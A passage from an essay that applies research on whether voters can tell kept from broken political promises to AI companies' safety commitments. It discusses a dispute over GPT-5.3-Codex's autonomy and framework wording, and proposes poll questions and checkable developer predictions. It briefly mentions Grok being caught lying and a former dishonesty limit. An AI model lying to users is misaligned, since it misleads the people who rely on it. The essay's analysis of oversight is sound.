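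The sixth pledge was to raise health spending every year in real terms. The researchers rated it partly kept, but respondents most often answered "not kept". The researchers acknowledge that this case was debatable. The head of the UK Statistics Authority had written that spending fell slightly over two years, but that it might also be fair to say it had changed little.

Duval's thesis includes a similar study of Canada, which he wrote with François Pétry. It uses the 2015 Canadian Election Study, which asked about seven promises the Conservatives had made in 2011. The table shows the answers from the half of respondents who saw the word "promises".

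| Promise | What the government did | Said "fulfilled" | Said "broken" | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let couples with children split their income for tax | Kept it | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| End the register of rifles and shotguns | Kept it | 44% | 16% | 40% |
| Give a tax credit for children's arts activities | Kept it | 40% | 14% | 46% |
| Let students with loans work part-time | Kept it | 23% | 14% | 62% |
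| End public subsidies to political parties | Kept it | 19% | 21% | 59% |
| Pass a law limiting senators' terms | Broke it | 8% | 33% | 59% |
| Buy new fighter jets | Broke it | 26% | 25% | 49% |

Across both halves of the sample, 68% of those who gave a verdict were right. If "not sure" counts as a wrong answer, the figure falls to about a third. Duval thinks the higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because some people who say they are unsure may know the answer but not want to admit that their own party broke a promise. The lower figure matters too, because voters who are really unsure whether a promise was kept can't reward or punish anyone for it.

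Even 68% is lower than the score of someone who knew nothing about Canadian politics and answered "fulfilled" every time. That person would have been right about five of the seven promises, or 71%. Comparing people's answers on kept and broken promises is more informative. Among those who saw the word "promises" and gave a verdict, 70% said "fulfilled" about the kept promises and 37% about the broken ones. Canadians could therefore tell the two apart, but they made many mistakes. The same caution applies to a conference paper by Pétry, Thomson and colleagues on 36 pledges in six countries, in which citizens were right 62% of the time on average.

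### Knowledge, loyalty and trust

Political knowledge helps people judge whether promises were kept. In Britain, the researchers estimated that people who got every question in a political quiz wrong had a 55% chance of recognising a kept promise, compared with 71% for those who got every question right. The chance of wrongly calling a broken promise kept was 16% for the first group and 6% for the second. In Sweden, Naurin and Oscarsson (2017), in *When and Why Are Voters Correct in Their Evaluations of Specific Government Performance?*, found that knowledge explained voters' accuracy better than loyalty to the governing parties did. According to Duval, they also found that people judged specific promises more accurately than vague ones.

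In Canada, people who spent more time following the news were more willing to judge whether a promise had been kept instead of saying "not sure", but their judgements were not clearly more accurate. Heavy coverage of AI could similarly leave people with firmer opinions about companies' promises without improving their judgement.

Party loyalty made people more likely to say that a promise had been kept, and distrust made them less likely to. Supporters of Canada's governing party had about twice the odds of being right about a kept promise and about 40% lower odds of being right about a broken one. Among Britons asked about promises that the government had at least partly kept, the chance of a favourable verdict was 54% for the least trusting and 83% for the most trusting. The researchers measured trust by asking how good a job each party would do in government, so it covers competence as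 well as honesty.

In *Are citizens good judges of government performance?*, Thomson and Brandenburg (2018) conclude that citizens can judge accurately whether promises were kept, but that distrust affects their judgments. The British survey asked half its respondents about parties' "proposals" instead of "promises", which weakened the effect of distrust. In Canada, the neutral wording made people's judgments more favourable but no more accurate overall. Respondents did slightly better on kept promises, but their accuracy on broken ones fell from 63% to 53%.

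Voters also don't always act on their judgments about whether promises were kept. The dissertation *Pledge-based accountability* finds that most voters care whether politicians break promises but care more about whether decisions match their own preferences. Similarly, a customer who wants more capable AI models may not mind learning that a company dropped a safety commitment.

### What a poll about AI companies should ask

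A poll on safety commitments should measure separately whether people have heard of a commitment, whether they know if the company kept it, and whether they trust the company. If pollsters asked only "Do you trust AI companies to keep their safety promises?", they would mostly learn about general attitudes, as with the surveys on politicians. Support for outside inspection is also separate, since someone can want inspectors without having heard of any safety framework.

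To measure knowledge, the poll would need to ask about promises whose outcome is known. It could name Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral and ask, "Did this company publish a safety framework by February 2025, as it had promised, or are you not sure?" Anthropic and OpenAI did, while Mistral still had none in June 2026. A respondent who answered yes for all three out of general trust in AI companies, or no out of distrust, would therefore get at least one wrong. Half the sample could see the question without "as it had promised", to show how much that phrase affects the answers.

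### How a novice can choose between experts

Few people would answer such questions from their own research. Most depend on the media. Duval studied 244 promises by Canada's Conservatives and found that news organisations alerted the public when the government broke one. For AI commitments, people also depend on watchdogs, specialists and the companies themselves, and these sources may contradict one another.

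In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably trust one of two rival experts more than the other. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and reputation among specialists, their interests, and their track records.

He thinks track records may be the best guide. Novices can judge part of a record even in a field they don't understand, because some claims become easy to check later. For example, only an astronomer can predict a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will see whether it happens. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that others don't.

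Arguments are harder to use, because a novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true. But the novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, but not proof, because a skilled debater can sound better informed than they are.

Agreement among experts counts for less when they rely on one another. Goldman shows this with probabilities. The strength of an expert's verdict as evidence is:

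Likelihood ratio = chance of the verdict if it is true ÷ chance of the verdict if it is false

Suppose an expert alleges a breach in 80% of cases where a company broke a promise and in 20% of cases where it didn't. An allegation is then four times as likely if the company broke its promise than if it kept it. A reader who initially thought a breach was 50% likely should now put the probability at 80%. If a second expert of the same quality investigates separately and agrees, the combined ratio is 4 × 4 = 16, and the probability rises to 94%. But if the second expert simply repeats whatever the first one says, they would agree whether or not the allegation was true, so the probability stays at 80%.

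Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting how many experts take each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not always true. A follower's agreement could carry some weight if, for example, the follower had chosen carefully whom to follow. Even if Coady is right, ten articles based on one watchdog's press release still give a reporter much weaker evidence than ten separate investigations.

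Interests are often easier to find out. Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer drug studies in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Evidence about interests helps most when only one side has something to gain.

### Applying the method to GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy, and about whether the evidence ruled out such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

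The Midas Project's track record includes being right that xAI missed its deadline for a safety framework, which anyone could confirm. That is a good reason to take its allegations seriously, but spotting a missed date requires different skills from judging a model's autonomy. OpenAI has far more experience testing models, but outsiders can't check most of its past judgements about what those models could do.

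Both sides had an interest in the outcome. OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model and a legal reason to deny a breach. The Midas Project campaigns for stronger rules, and a proven breach would help its campaign, though OpenAI had more money at stake.

Three outside readers agreed with the Midas Project about the wording, and OpenAI's own experts agreed with the company about autonomy. Neither group was independent enough for its agreement to be strong evidence.

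The Midas Project answered both of OpenAI's main points, while OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy. On this evidence, the Midas Project's replies were somewhat better. Readers may want to check whether OpenAI had a chance to respond, because the side that speaks last can look stronger than it is.

Overall, this evidence slightly favours the Midas Project on what the framework meant and leaves the question of autonomy open. Readers can also judge the first question for themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes this approach from judging the experts and notes that it looks unpromising because experts have better training, but OpenAI wrote the condition in English, so a careful reader can compare it with both interpretations. Reading the condition won't settle the question of autonomy, because it doesn't show how long the model can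 work alone.

### Promises that leave nothing to notice

Voters experience some policies directly. British students knew what they paid in tuition fees, and taxpayers could see their tax allowance on a payslip. But voters don't need direct experience to judge whether a promise was kept. The tuition pledge also received heavy coverage, and the Liberal Democrats publicly apologised for breaking it.

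The two broken promises in Canada suggest that a visible event helps people judge whether a promise was kept. Few Canadians would have felt the effect of either broken promise. About four in five of those who gave a verdict on senators' terms were right, but verdicts on fighter jets split almost evenly. Canada's Supreme Court had unanimously rejected the Senate plan, whereas the jets were much discussed but never arrived. Two promises are too few to prove that the ruling made the difference. A safeguard against a rare disaster is more like the jets, because no disaster happens whether the safeguard works or the company never installed it and was lucky.

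Researchers could check voters' answers only because public documents showed what governments had done. They could run a similar test on whether AI companies published their frameworks, but not on whether OpenAI would have been right to call a model safe. Even when users can see a model's behaviour, they may not be able to judge whether the company kept its promise. Someone might catch Grok in a lie without knowing whether it was dishonest more than half the time, xAI's former limit.

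Companies could help non-experts judge them by publishing predictions that outsiders can later check, as astronomers do with eclipses. For instance, before an independent evaluator tests a model, the developer could publish the range in which it expects the score to fall. After a dozen such tests, anyone could count how often the developer had been right, provided the evaluator chose the tests and published every result. A good record would be evidence that the company understands its models' abilities, but not that its safeguards would work in an emergency.
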